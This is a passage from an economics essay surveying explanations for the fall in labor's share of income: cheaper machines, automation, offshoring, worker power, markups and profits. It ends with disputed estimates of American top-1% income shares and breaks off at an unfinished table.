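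All four series fall in the last period, and the corporate one hardly falls before it. The corporate series then falls by 3.3 points per decade, or about 8.6 points between 1996 and 2022, and neither housing nor the unincorporated self-employed can explain this decline. If relabeled profit and pay in shares each accounted for a third of it, about 3 points would remain before any adjustment for depreciation. This is a rough guide, because those two estimates come from other periods. The evidence for a real decline is therefore strongest after about 2000, but the decline could be much smaller than the published series suggests. There may be no decline at all if software and research are not counted as investment.

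Karabarbounis concludes that the decline is real. Averaged across his methods and measures, it is 6.9 percentage points since 1946 and 5.4 since 1929. He finds that the labor share fell in 16 of 20 American industries between 1987 and 2021, and in most other large economies, and thinks the same measurement problems are unlikely to have affected them all. Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield were more guarded in a 2022 review. They call the decline "apparent" and note that the effects attributed to the published explanations add up to many times its size.

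Most of the income that these corrections return to labor goes to well-paid people, such as doctors who own their practices and engineers with stock options. The share of income going to ordinary employees fell much more than the labor share as a whole. Elsby and colleagues find that the bottom 90% of employees received 75% of all employee pay in 1948 and 54% in 2010. Combined with their figures for employees' share of output, this means that the bottom 90%'s share of nonfarm business output fell from about 43% to about 29%, while the share of all employees fell by less than 4 percentage points.

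## Technology, trade and bargaining power as causes

The fifth of the seven claims is that accumulation itself causes the labor share to fall. Economists have attributed the recent decline to cheaper machines, automation, trade, workers' weaker bargaining power and the growing profits of dominant firms. Within any one country, all these changes happened in the same few decades, so economists usually compare countries or industries to separate their effects.

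### Cheaper machines

Since 1975, investment goods such as machinery and computers have become about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods around the world. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, conclude that this price change explains about half of the worldwide fall in the corporate labor share, from roughly 64% to 59%.

Cheaper machines lead firms to use more capital per worker, which lowers the labor share if σ is above 1. The equation that the two economists estimate is approximately

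change in labor share = (1 − labor share) × (σ − 1) × percentage change in the relative price of investment goods

They measured long-run trends in 58 countries and found that the labor share fell more where investment goods became cheaper faster. The relationship implies a σ of about 1.25. With a labor share of 60%, a 25% fall in investment prices then lowers the share by 0.4 × 0.25 × 25%, or 2.5 points. In their full model, cheaper investment goods account for 2.6 points of the 5-point decline. Because they compare countries, a worldwide fall in both the labor share and investment prices could not produce this result by itself. The estimate hardly changes when they allow for rising markups or a more skilled workforce. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant when they use labor shares for whole economies instead of corporations.

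The main objection is that most other estimates of σ are below 1, in which case cheaper machines would raise the labor share. Glover and Short (2019) estimated a σ near or below 1 from Karabarbounis and Neiman's data. Part of the disagreement concerns interest rates. The yearly cost of using a machine is roughly its price times the sum of the interest and depreciation rates. A machine that costs $100 costs $15 a year to use if interest is 5% and depreciation is 10%. If its price falls to $75 but interest rises to 10%, it still costs $15 a year. Karabarbounis and Neiman assume that interest rates have no long-run trend. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, report that the correlation between investment prices and labor shares disappears once Glover and Short take interest rates into account.

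Grossman and Oberfield also object that investment goods were already getting cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. This objection is weaker, because in Karabarbounis and Neiman's data the price fell only about 2% per decade before 1980 and about 10% per decade after.

American data after 2000 are harder to reconcile with the theory. Elsby and colleagues show that capital per worker grew more slowly in the 2000s, when the labor share fell fastest. Hourly pay also stagnated, although cheaper machines should have raised it. Across 59 industries, employees' share of income did not fall most where equipment prices fell most, and the weak relationship between the two is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Joachim Hubmer found in 2020 that labor shares fell more in industries that rely on equipment rather than buildings, which fits the theory better. But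 Grossman and Oberfield point out that his conclusion about the whole economy depends on assuming that capital as a whole easily replaces labor.

### Automation and the task model

In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's theory, machines can reduce the labor share even if σ is below 1. They treat production as a range of tasks, each done by workers or by machines. When a new technology lets machines do a task more cheaply, firms use them to replace the workers who did it. Lower costs also lead firms to expand, which raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks. People also invent new tasks that machines cannot yet do.

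Suppose that machines do *m* tasks and people do *n*, and that a unit of capital and a unit of labor are equally productive in the tasks they perform. Then

capital income / labor income = (m/n)^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution with the division of tasks held fixed. The table applies the formula to an economy with 100 tasks and a σ of 0.5, in which capital per worker, the wage and the return on capital each start at 100.

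| | Tasks done by machines | Capital per worker | Labor share | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 100 | 69% | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take over five more tasks | 45 | 100 | 60% | 89 | 134 |
| Capital grows until its return is back to normal | 45 | 126 | 65% | 106 | 100 |

Automation lowers the labor share by nine points and reduces wages at first, because displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks. It also makes capital more profitable, so owners accumulate more of it. With σ below 1, this accumulation reverses part of the fall in the labor share. Workers end up with higher pay but a smaller share of income than before automation.

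New tasks can restore the rest. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks replace the oldest ones, which machines usually do. If five new tasks for people replace five that machines did, the division returns to 40 and 60 and the labor share to 69%. They argue that automation makes labor cheaper, which makes inventing new tasks for people more profitable. But automation and the creation of new tasks need not balance.

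In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how displacement by automation and the creation of new tasks affected the demand for labor in American industries. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand by about 0.5% a year, and new tasks raised it by almost as much. Between 1987 and 2017, the displacement effect rose to about 0.7% a year, while the effect of new tasks fell to about 0.35%. These figures fit the timing of the decline in labor's share well, but they are not independent evidence of its cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from falls in industries' labor shares that wages and capital costs do not explain, so an industry that raised its markups would also appear to have automated.

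Their evidence on worker groups has a similar limitation. In a 2022 article, they divided Americans into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. Relative pay fell for groups that had specialized in routine work in rapidly automating industries, and these declines account for 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure since 1980. This is strong evidence that automation affected how pay was divided among workers, but that division can change without affecting labor's total share.

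Studies of robots measure the technology directly. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in American areas more exposed to robots, wages and employment fell relative to other areas. Exposure to other kinds of capital had the opposite effect, which supports the view that robots differ from ordinary machines. There were no labor share data for these areas, but there were for Germany, where Wolfgang Dauth and his coauthors found that the labor share fell in the more exposed areas relative to others, although total employment did not.

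In 2018, David Autor and Anna Salomons estimated how much automation had reduced the labor share across whole economies. They compared productivity growth across industries in 19 rich countries and attributed to automation a fall of about 7 percentage points between 1970 and 2007, from a starting level of 67%. They acknowledge that they cannot separate automation from other sources of productivity growth.

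Grossman and Oberfield have a more serious objection. Suppose that a new method makes workers 10% more productive. At an unchanged wage, labor becomes cheaper for the firm, and with σ below 1 the firm spends a smaller share of its costs on it. Industries that adopt the method first will therefore show falling labor shares. But if wages throughout the economy then rise by 10%, labor costs firms as much as it did before, and the national labor share returns to its old level. Autor and Salomons estimate a coefficient of −0.58 for the effect of productivity growth on industries' labor shares. By Grossman and Oberfield's calculation, it would be about −0.54 if all progress were of this harmless kind. The industry data are thus consistent with a large national effect from automation and also with none. (For AI, Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) finds no fall in the American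 labor share between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and early 2026, after excluding customs duties and similar taxes from income.)

### Offshoring

Trade can lower the labor share without any change in technology. Suppose an American shirt company produces $100 of value. Sewing adds $40, of which $32 is wages, and design and sales add $60, of which $30 is wages. The labor share is 62%. If the company starts buying its sewing abroad, only the $60 from design and sales still counts as American output, and the labor share falls to 50%, even though nobody in design or sales has taken a pay cut.

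To test this explanation, Elsby and colleagues calculated each American industry's import exposure, which is how much more value the industry would have to produce if the country made all its imports at home. They compared the growth in exposure from 1993 to 2010 with the change in employees' share of each industry's income from 1987 to 2011. The share fell by 0.87 points for each extra percentage point of exposure. At that rate, the average increase in exposure accounts for 3.3 points of the total fall of 3.9.

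Elsby and colleagues say that the result does not establish causation. An industry may import more because its domestic labor costs are high, or because the same computers that automate its factories help it manage foreign suppliers. Their measure also treats all imports alike, whether they come from low-wage China or high-wage Germany. Christian vom Lehn addressed the first problem in 2018 by using China's exports to other rich countries to isolate growth in Chinese supply, and still found larger falls in labor shares where imports grew more. But in a 2020 study of manufacturing, Autor and his coauthors found no larger decline in labor shares in industries that faced more Chinese competition.

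Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that trade is important because more than 90% of the global decline occurred within industries. If trade had simply moved rich countries out of labor-intensive industries, the decline would have come from changes in the sizes of industries. The labor share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where this kind of specialization should have raised it. But neither point rules out offshoring. A shirt company that moves its sewing abroad stays in the same industry, so the decline in its labor share counts as a decline within that industry. And a stage of production that uses much labor by American standards may use little by Chinese standards, so moving it could lower the labor share in both countries.

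### The rents workers used to share

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, emphasize bargaining power. Some workers earn more than their skills would bring them elsewhere because a union or a strong position within a firm gives them part of its profit. Economists call this extra pay labor rents. Suppose a factory produces $100 of value and its workers would accept $60, but their union obtains $70. If the union disappears, the labor share can fall from 70% to 60% even if the machines and output stay the same.

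Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, link measures of reduced worker power to lower wages and higher profit shares, using data on individuals, industries and states. They measure workers' rents as the extra pay that people in unions, large firms and high-paying industries receive over comparable workers elsewhere. By their estimate, these rents fell from about 12% of nonfinancial corporations' value added in the early 1980s to about 6% in the 2010s, enough to account for the whole decline in those corporations' labor share.

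According to VoxEU's *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, industries that lost more labor rents also had larger falls in their labor shares, and lost rents explain considerably more of the pattern than rising concentration does. The comparison is partly circular because rents are part of pay, so an industry in which they shrink will tend to have a falling labor share whatever caused the loss. Brookings' *Declining worker power and American economic performance* argues separately, from the wider economy, that growing monopoly power is hard to reconcile with the fall in average unemployment and inflation since the early 1980s. Declining worker power is easier to reconcile with that fall because employers can hire more people before wages start to push up prices.

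The evidence on unions is less clear. Grossman and Oberfield put the union pay premium at 15% to 25% at its height and report that membership fell from about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s to 6% in 2019. If unions raised members' pay by 20%, the premium fell from about 6% of all pay to about 1% today. With a labor share near 60%, that drop would have lowered the share by about 3 points if all of it went to profits. But membership had already fallen to 9% by 2000, so less than half a point of this loss would have come afterwards, when the evidence for a real decline in the labor share is strongest.

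Elsby and colleagues found that labor shares fell somewhat more in industries where union coverage fell more. This relationship would explain 1.5 points of the decline, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or more than 3 points. The relationship also disappears once they account for imports. However, comparisons between industries may miss some of the effect of unions, because nonunion firms often matched union pay or raised wages to keep unions out. Farber and his coauthors compared states since 1929, using the same policy changes as in their study of income inequality, and found that labor shares rose with union membership.

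This explanation also conflicts with the one based on cheaper machines. If a union sets the wage and the firm then decides how many people to employ, higher wages raise the labor share only when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, the firm replaces so many workers that their total pay falls relative to profits. Karabarbounis and Neiman's explanation requires σ to be above 1. Both explanations can be right only if unions also influence staffing, or if they mainly win workers a share of profits that the firm would earn anyway.

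### Why the estimates add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield find that the published explanations add up to three or four times the actual decline. The table includes two explanations from their review not discussed above. One is the price of imported materials, which can reduce the labor share if firms cannot easily use less of them. The other is the aging of the workforce. Older workers change jobs less often, which may make it harder for them to bargain for higher pay.

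| Explanation | Estimated effect on the labor share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper investment goods | 2.6 of 5 points | Global, since 1975 |
| Automation, inferred from productivity | About 7 points | 19 rich countries, 1970–2007 |
| Import exposure | 3.3 of 3.9 points | United States, 1987–2011 |
| Lower union coverage | 1.5 of 3.9 points, not significant | United States, 1987–2011 |
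| Dearer imported materials | 6.2 points in an industry with average price growth, relative to one with none | United States |
| Aging workers | 59% of the decline | United States, since 1980 |

The estimated effects of imports, unions and aging alone add up to about 180% of the decline in the American labor share, although the studies do not all measure that decline the same way.

Several of these studies probably describe different parts of the same event. Suppose cheaper communications allow a furniture maker to buy its parts abroad. It closes its parts workshop, automates assembly and no longer deals with a union, and its profits rise. Studies of imports, robots and unions could each attribute the same fall in the labor share to their own subject. In Elsby and colleagues' regressions, for example, an apparent union effect of 1.5 points disappears when imports are included. More data of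 the same kind may not separate the causes, because they occur together in the same industries.

Extending results from individual industries to the whole economy also complicates the estimates for both trade and automation. Comparing industries shows where the labor share fell more, but it leaves out changes in wages and interest rates that affect all industries and could offset the loss or add to it.

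Grossman and Oberfield also suspect that researchers, knowing that the labor share fell, looked for forces that would lower it and neglected those that would raise it. If some forces pushed the share down by 12 points and others pushed it up by 7, the net fall would be 5 points. Accurate studies of the downward forces alone could then together explain more than twice the net decline.

### Marx's machines and Piketty's accumulation

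The explanation based on cheaper machines is closest to Piketty's. In both, firms use more capital per worker, and capital's share rises because σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1. Piketty attributes the increase in capital per worker to slow growth and steady saving, while Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute it to technical progress in making capital goods. Low estimates of σ are equally strong evidence against both explanations.

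Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory is closer to Marx's account of machinery. The Wiltshire farmers Marx described brought in machines when labor became scarce and wages rose, and firms in the task model automate when machines become cheaper than workers. Displaced workers then compete for the remaining jobs, as in Marx's industrial reserve army. But Marx gave much less weight to new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate offset almost all displacement for forty years after the Second World War. The task model also separates automation from accumulation. At a σ of 0.5, more capital of the existing kind raises labor's share, so accumulation can explain the fall only if it also leads to inventions that replace workers. Marx thought it did, because competition forces owners to invest in new methods.

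Offshoring resembles the reserve army too, because it makes domestic workers compete with foreign ones. The loss of bargaining power is harder to classify. Stansbury and Summers attribute it to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, shareholder activism and "ruthless" management. Congress's failure to raise the minimum wage has little to do with accumulation. But Grossman and Oberfield cite research suggesting that new technology and offshoring helped weaken unions by reducing demand for less skilled workers and giving skilled workers better alternatives to union jobs. Marx's explanation is stronger if more of the decline in unions happened this way, but economists have not established how much did.

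## Profits and rents as causes

The capital share combines the required return on capital with economic profit, and the two can move in opposite directions. To separate them, economists calculate profit as a remainder:

economic profit = output − labor income − required return × value of capital

The table applies this to an economy where the capital stock stays the same but investors come to accept a lower return.

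| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Labor income | 60 | 58 |
| Value of capital | 200 | 200 |
| Required return | 12% | 9% |
| Required payments for capital | 24 | 18 |
| Economic profit | 16 | 24 |

The nonlabor share of income rose from 40% to 42%. Within it, required payments for capital fell by a quarter, or 6 points, while economic profit rose by half, or 8 points. Counting all nonlabor income as capital's would therefore show capital's share rising even though the required payments fell. Only 2 of the 8 points of added profit came from workers, and the other 6 came from the lower required return. People who own both the capital and the firms' profits therefore gained only 2 points.

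The profit that companies report differs from economic profit because accountants subtract interest and depreciation when calculating it, but not the return that shareholders require. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reported that American profit margins had reached a record 14.9% of GDP. That figure included the ordinary return on shareholders' capital as well as any economic profit.

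### Barkai's estimate

Most firms own their buildings and equipment, so there is no rent to measure what a year's use costs. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) estimates this cost by calculating a required return for each type of capital. Barkai takes the rate firms pay for borrowed money and shareholders' funds, subtracts the expected rise in the asset's price, adds depreciation and adjusts for taxes. In his example, a firm has an office worth $880,000 with a required return of 5%, and laptops worth $70,000 with a required return of 41%, which is higher mostly because laptops lose value quickly. Its capital costs $72,700 a year. If the firm adds $500,000 in value and pays its employees $360,000, the remaining $67,300, or 13% of value added, is economic profit.

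Barkai applied this method to data on American nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014. The table gives the values from the trend lines he fitted.

| | 1984 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of borrowed and shareholders' funds | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Required return, including depreciation and taxes | 18.9% | 13.3% |
| Required payments for capital, as a share of value added | 32% | 25% |
| Economic profit, as a share of value added | −5.6% | 7.9% |

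The labor share fell by 11% of its starting level and the share of required payments for capital fell by 22%, so the share of economic profit rose. For each dollar that corporations spent on labor, they spent 49 cents on capital in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. This figure should have risen if firms had easily replaced workers with capital, as Piketty's theory and the theory of cheaper machines assume. One would expect it to fall if capital became cheaper and σ is below 1.

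The level of profit is less certain than its increase. A profit of −5.6% in 1984 means that corporations did not cover the cost of their capital, which suggests that the method overstates the required return for that year. According to AcaWiki's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, a 2016 draft put profit at 2.2% in 1984 and 15.7% in 2014. Both figures are about eight points higher, but the increase is the same, at 13.5 points.

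Barkai also compared industries, which required no estimate of capital costs. Labor shares fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated. If the same relationship held across the economy, rising concentration would account for most of the national decline. Like the other explanations, this one rests on a correlation and would leave little of the decline for the rest to explain.

### Sales moving to large firms

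An industry's labor share can fall even if every firm's labor share stays the same. For example, if a small firm pays workers 64% of its value added, a large one pays them 50%, and each produces half of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share is 57%. If the large firm grows to produce 70% of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share falls to about 54%.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, tested this explanation with Economic Census records on American firms in six broad sectors since 1982. In their model,

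labor share of a firm = α / markup

where α depends on the technology. With α at 70%, a markup of 1.1 gives the small firm's labor share of 64%, and a markup of 1.4 gives the large firm's 50%. The most efficient firms have lower costs, so they can charge less than their rivals and still have a higher markup. If customers start comparing prices more carefully, for example because they shop online, these firms win more of the market. Tougher competition can therefore make an industry more concentrated and lower its labor share.

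The census records fit this account. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and labor shares fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. The decline occurred largely because sales and value added moved between firms, while the labor share of the average firm fell much less. Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement was the main cause, because productivity and innovation grew faster in the concentrating industries and because European countries with stricter enforcement had similar trends. They also note that technology may favor large firms directly. Walmart, for example, built supply-management systems that smaller retailers could hardly have afforded.

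### Markups and overheads

If dominant firms cause the decline through their prices, markups should have risen. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated them from the accounts of publicly traded American companies between 1955 and 2016. Accounts do not show marginal cost, so the economists inferred it from the inputs that a firm can vary quickly, such as materials and production workers:

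markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on variable inputs

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more variable inputs. If it is 0.85 and the firm spends $70 on those inputs for every $100 of sales, the markup is 0.85 × 100/70, or 1.21, so the price is 21% above marginal cost.

By this method, the average markup rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups went up sharply and because high-markup firms gained sales. De Loecker and colleagues also estimated that profit after all costs rose from about 1% of sales to about 8%.

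These figures imply that most of the higher markup did not become profit. A markup is price divided by marginal cost, which equals

(price / average cost) × (average cost / marginal cost)

If the profit rate rises from 1% to 8%, price rises from 1.01 to 1.09 times average cost. For the markup of price over marginal cost to rise from 1.21 to 1.61 over the same period, average cost must have risen from about 1.2 to about 1.5 times marginal cost. This gap widens when firms spend more on overheads such as research, software and advertising. It would then account for about three quarters of the rise in markups, and profit for only a quarter. In 2019, Susanto Basu and Chad Syverson each questioned whether such large markups were consistent with what is known about profits and production costs.

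The labor share raises a similar doubt. If every firm's markup had risen from 1.21 to 1.61 while technology stayed the same, a labor share of 64% would have fallen to 48%, according to the formula from Autor and colleagues. The actual decline was much smaller. Part of the reason may be that some of a higher markup goes to overheads such as the salaries of managers, engineers and sales staff.

James Traina showed in 2018 that the measured markup depends heavily on which costs count as variable. Companies report the cost of goods sold separately from selling, general and administrative expenses. Suppose a company with sales of $100 cuts its cost of goods sold from $70 to $60, while its other expenses rise from $15 to $25. The ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold rises from 1.43 to 1.67, but the ratio of sales to both kinds of cost stays at 1.18. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting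 for Factorless Income*, confirm that the markup is essentially flat if both kinds count as variable. They suggest that companies may have reclassified costs, outsourced work or spent more on intangible assets. De Loecker and colleagues reply that overheads rose only from 15% to 21% of total costs, and that firms raised prices more than enough to cover them.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) raise a more basic challenge about the data. Their comment, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, which has the same title as the original, found that De Loecker and colleagues had left out 27% of the available observations without saying so in the article. Most were from companies that did not report selling and administrative expenses separately, which the basic method does not require. With these observations restored, almost the whole rise in markups came from finance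 and insurance. The database counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually omits its interest payments from costs, so the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rises from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues answered in 2025 that a few small drug companies with costs but almost no sales had distorted this result. Benkard and colleagues then dropped the whole pharmaceutical industry, and the result hardly changed, which seems to settle that point in Benkard and colleagues' favor. Jonathan Baker and Fiona Scott Morton still defend the view that American market power has grown for decades, relying on the agreement of several studies whose methods have different weaknesses.

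Sales moved from low-markup to high-markup firms in both versions of the data. But markups within firms, which rose in the original article, fell on average in the fuller data. The evidence for a shift toward large firms with low labor shares is therefore much stronger than the evidence that firms in general gained the power to raise prices.

### Missing capital or a higher required return

Barkai's estimate of economic profit does not use markups, so these criticisms do not affect it. It does depend on the value of capital and the required return, and an error in either could make profit appear to rise. In the table at the start of this section, profit rises from 16 to 24. If statisticians had missed assets such as brands and business methods, and capital in the second year was really worth 289 rather than 200, required payments would be 26 and profit would still be 16. (This ignores the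 effect of the missing investment on output.) Profit would also stay at 16 if capital was worth 200 but investors required a 13% return instead of 9%.

Karabarbounis and Neiman call the income that neither labor nor measured capital accounts for "factorless income". They test whether it is economic profit, a return on unmeasured capital, or a sign that capital costs firms more than bond yields suggest.

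Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that all the income left after wages and estimated payments for capital is profit, because profit calculated this way moves closely in the opposite direction to interest rates. Real interest rates jumped by nearly 10 percentage points between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, then slowly fell to near zero. Calculated profit fell and then rose, but it is still lower than in the 1960s and 1970s. Barkai's data begin in 1984, when interest rates were unusually high, which makes the later rise in profit look new. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's data, the labor share of the private sector fell from about 60% before 1980 to 56% in 2016. If profit's share also fell over that longer period, the share of required payments for capital must have risen. The share for information technology alone rose from almost nothing to about 5% of value added. Capital could therefore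 still help explain the fall in the labor share over the half century, even if all the leftover income is counted as profit.

Karabarbounis and Neiman argue that missing capital could plausibly explain all factorless income in recent decades. But before 1970 it would have to be worth nearly 60% of the entire capital stock, which they find hard to believe. Barkai tried many assumptions about missing intangible capital, and none accounted for the whole increase in profit. Those that accounted for most of it required missing capital in 2014 to be worth much more than all the capital measured in the national accounts. This is because a lower cost of funds also makes missing capital cheaper to use, so the missing stock has to grow much faster than output to absorb the extra income. Autor and colleagues add that the accounting treatment of intangibles cannot explain why payroll fell relative to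 sales.

Karabarbounis and Neiman find the cost of capital the most promising explanation for factorless income. Barkai assumes that shareholders always require 5 percentage points more than the yield on ten-year government bonds as compensation for risk. If this risk premium rose as bond yields fell, capital stayed expensive and he overstates the increase in profit. The cost of funds that would eliminate factorless income has stayed between about 5% and somewhat over 10% for half a century, and it rose between the 1980s and the 2000s. Karabarbounis and Neiman say they cannot explain why it diverged from bond yields. Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio concluded in 2018 that risk premiums, market power and unmeasured intangible capital had all increased. But Barkai cites several stock market studies in which the risk premium was constant or fell after the early 1980s.

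### Who received the gains

The division between profit and required return matters less to shareholders, who receive both. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) examines why the real value of American corporate shares per person grew by 7.2% a year between 1989 and 2017, or roughly sevenfold. It attributes 40% of the increase to shareholders receiving a larger part of companies' output, mainly at the expense of employees. Economic growth accounts for 25%, a lower price of risk for 21% and lower interest rates for 14%. An earlier draft by Lettau and colleagues attributed 54% to rents that moved to shareholders, so the size of the effect depends on the model. The lower price of risk is also evidence against the view that a rising risk premium explains factorless income.

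Piketty's β, the ratio of wealth to income, can rise even if nobody saves more or builds anything. When investors expect companies to keep more of what they produce, stock prices rise, and β rises with them. Because rich households own most stock, this also tends to increase the share of wealth held at the top.

Some profit goes to owners who earn it largely through their own work. In a 2019 study of pass-through businesses, Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick linked the tax records of 11 million American firms to their owners. They found that, among top earners, pass-through profit goes mainly to working-age owners of mid-sized private firms in skilled fields, such as medical practices, law firms and consultancies. They attribute three quarters of this profit to the owner's skill, contacts and effort, based on how far profit falls after such owners retire or die early. On that basis, the typical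 top earner receives most of their income from work.

Because many pass-through firms are corporations, this means that part of what Barkai measures as profit is owners' pay. The result for top earners is harder to interpret. A car dealer's profit, for example, may depend both on the dealer's talent and on an exclusive right to sell one brand in the area. The drop in profit after an owner's death shows that the firm needed the owner, but not whether new competitors could have reduced the profit.

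### Centralization and monopoly capital

Economists influenced by Marx gave monopoly a central role long before the recent decline. In 1938 the Polish economist Michał Kalecki argued that labor's share depends on the "degree of monopoly", meaning firms' ability to set prices above their costs. In the version of his theory that he published in 1954,

labor share = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)(j + 1))

where k is sales divided by the cost of wages and materials, and j is the cost of materials divided by wages. If j is 1.5 and k rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the labor share falls from 67% to 57%. Nobody has to accumulate more capital for this to happen. But k measures the gap between prices and costs without identifying its cause. Kalecki himself listed industrial concentration, advertising, overheads and the strength of unions as influences on it, and economists still disagree about their relative importance.

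Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy extended this view in *Monopoly Capital* (1966). They argued that giant corporations avoid price wars but keep cutting costs, so the surplus of output over necessary costs tends to rise. This rising surplus replaced Marx's falling rate of profit in their theory. They expected the surplus to exceed the opportunities for profitable investment and the economy to stagnate. An appendix estimated that the surplus grew from 47% of American output in 1929 to 56% in 1963. These figures include government spending and much of the cost of selling goods, so they are not comparable with economic profit. Barkai's finding of high profits with too little new investment to offset cheaper capital resembles what Baran and Sweezy expected.

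Rising rents also fit Marx's centralization better than they fit accumulation through saving. Barkai's trend figures imply that the capital stock grew from about 1.7 to 1.9 times annual value added, so some capital accumulated, but required payments for capital fell. The same figures allow a rough test of Marx's prediction that capital's share would rise while the rate of profit fell. All income after wages and indirect taxes rose from 26% to 33% of value added. Relative to the capital stock, this income rose from about 16% to 17.5%, before subtracting depreciation. Capital's share therefore rose, as Marx predicted, but the rate of profit did not fall.

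One objection to attributing large firms' profits to monopoly is that the firms may have grown because they were more efficient and customers became more sensitive to price. In that case, their profits reflect competition and may attract rivals. This objection is much stronger against Baran and Sweezy than against Marx, who argued that competition drives centralization. A second objection is that national concentration can rise while customers gain choices. When a national chain opens in a town with one grocer, the chain's share of national sales grows, but the grocer loses a local monopoly. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reports that concentration may be falling in narrowly defined markets.

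The history is also hard for the monopoly school to explain. Karabarbounis and Neiman calculate that the profit share fell substantially between the 1970s and the 1980s, soon after Baran and Sweezy had predicted a rising surplus. Higher profits also need not come from market power, since employers who stop sharing rents with their workers earn more even if they charge the same prices.

Accumulation could still have contributed indirectly. Abundant saving lowers interest rates, and cheap credit makes it easier for large firms to buy others, as in Marx's account of centralization. Karabarbounis and Neiman mention easier merger financing as a possible reason why calculated profit rises when interest rates fall, but they do not test it. If merger financing proved important, saving would have raised capital's share by helping firms combine, even with σ below 1.

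## Disputed estimates of top incomes in the United States

Higher profits make firms more valuable to their owners, but profit data do not identify the owners. Economists rely mainly on tax returns to estimate how income is divided among people, and their estimates differ widely. *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter, 2019) compares three estimates of the share of income that the richest 1% of Americans received in 2014: 21.5% according to Piketty and Saez, 16.7% according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and 13.1% according to Auten and Splinter themselves. Gerald Auten worked at the US Treasury, and David Splinter works for Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

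Part of this spread comes from definitions. Piketty and Saez, in a series first published in 2003, count the market income that people report on tax returns, including gains from selling assets. The CBO adds benefits such as Social Security. Auten and Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), distribute all national income, as Piketty, Saez and Gabriel Zucman did in *Distributional National Accounts* (2018). Piketty, Saez and Zucman put the top 1% share before tax at 20.2% for 2014, while Auten and Splinter put it at 14.2%. Both teams start from the same tax data, so most of this 6-point gap comes from how they assign income missing from tax returns.

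### Income missing from tax returns

In recent years, tax returns have covered about 60% of national income. The rest includes employer-paid health insurance, retained corporate profits, investment income inside retirement accounts, the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and income hidden from the tax authorities. No record links most of this income to individuals, so economists have to estimate who receives it.

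The income missing from tax returns has also changed. Auten and Splinter estimate that the top 1%'s missing capital income fell from 4% to 2% of national income between 1962 and 2019, mainly because corporations retained less profit. Over the same period, the missing labor income of the bottom 90% rose from 4% to 12%, as health benefits and payroll taxes grew. If these estimates are right, tax returns alone understate the top 1%'s share of income in the 1960s and overstate it today.

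The Tax Reform Act of 1986 complicates the comparison further. Before the reform, the top tax rate was 50% on personal income and 46% on corporate profit, and the gap had been much larger in earlier decades. Owners could save tax by leaving profit in an ordinary corporation, where it did not appear on their personal returns. The reform cut the top personal rate to 28%, below the new corporate rate of 34%, and many owners switched to pass-through businesses.

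Suppose a company earns $1 million, pays its owner a salary of $200,000 and retains the rest. If it becomes a pass-through business, the owner's reported income rises from $200,000 to $1 million, even though the business has not changed. In the Piketty-Saez series, the top 1% share rose from 11.8% in 1987 to 14.7% in 1988. Auten and Splinter reduce this distortion by counting retained profit in every year, which adds 2.3 points to the top share in 1960 and 0.7 in 2019. They also remove business losses that the 1986 law would have disallowed. Their series still rises from 9.7% to 11.2% between 1987 and 1988, partly because people delayed income until the lower rates applied.

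Falling marriage rates also distort the older series, because it ranks tax units (single people or couples who file together). In a town of 200 married couples, the top 1% is two couples. If 100 of the poorer couples divorce, the town has 300 tax units and the top 1% is three couples, so its share rises even if nobody's income changes. In the United States, marriage fell much less among the richest 1% than among everyone else. Auten and Splinter instead rank individuals by income adjusted for family size, which lowers the top 1%'s share by 0.6 percentage points in 1960 and 1.6 in 2019.

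Piketty and colleagues also count retained profit and divide each couple's income equally between the spouses. The tax reform and the choice of household or individual as the unit therefore explain much more of the gap between the old series and the two newer ones than of the gap between the newer ones.

### Choices that divide the two teams

The table gives Auten and Splinter's estimates of how much several choices add to the gap in the top 1% share for 2014. They changed one assumption at a time, so the effects do not add up exactly to the total gap. The last two rows affect only income after tax.

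| | Auten and Splinter | Piketty and colleagues | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
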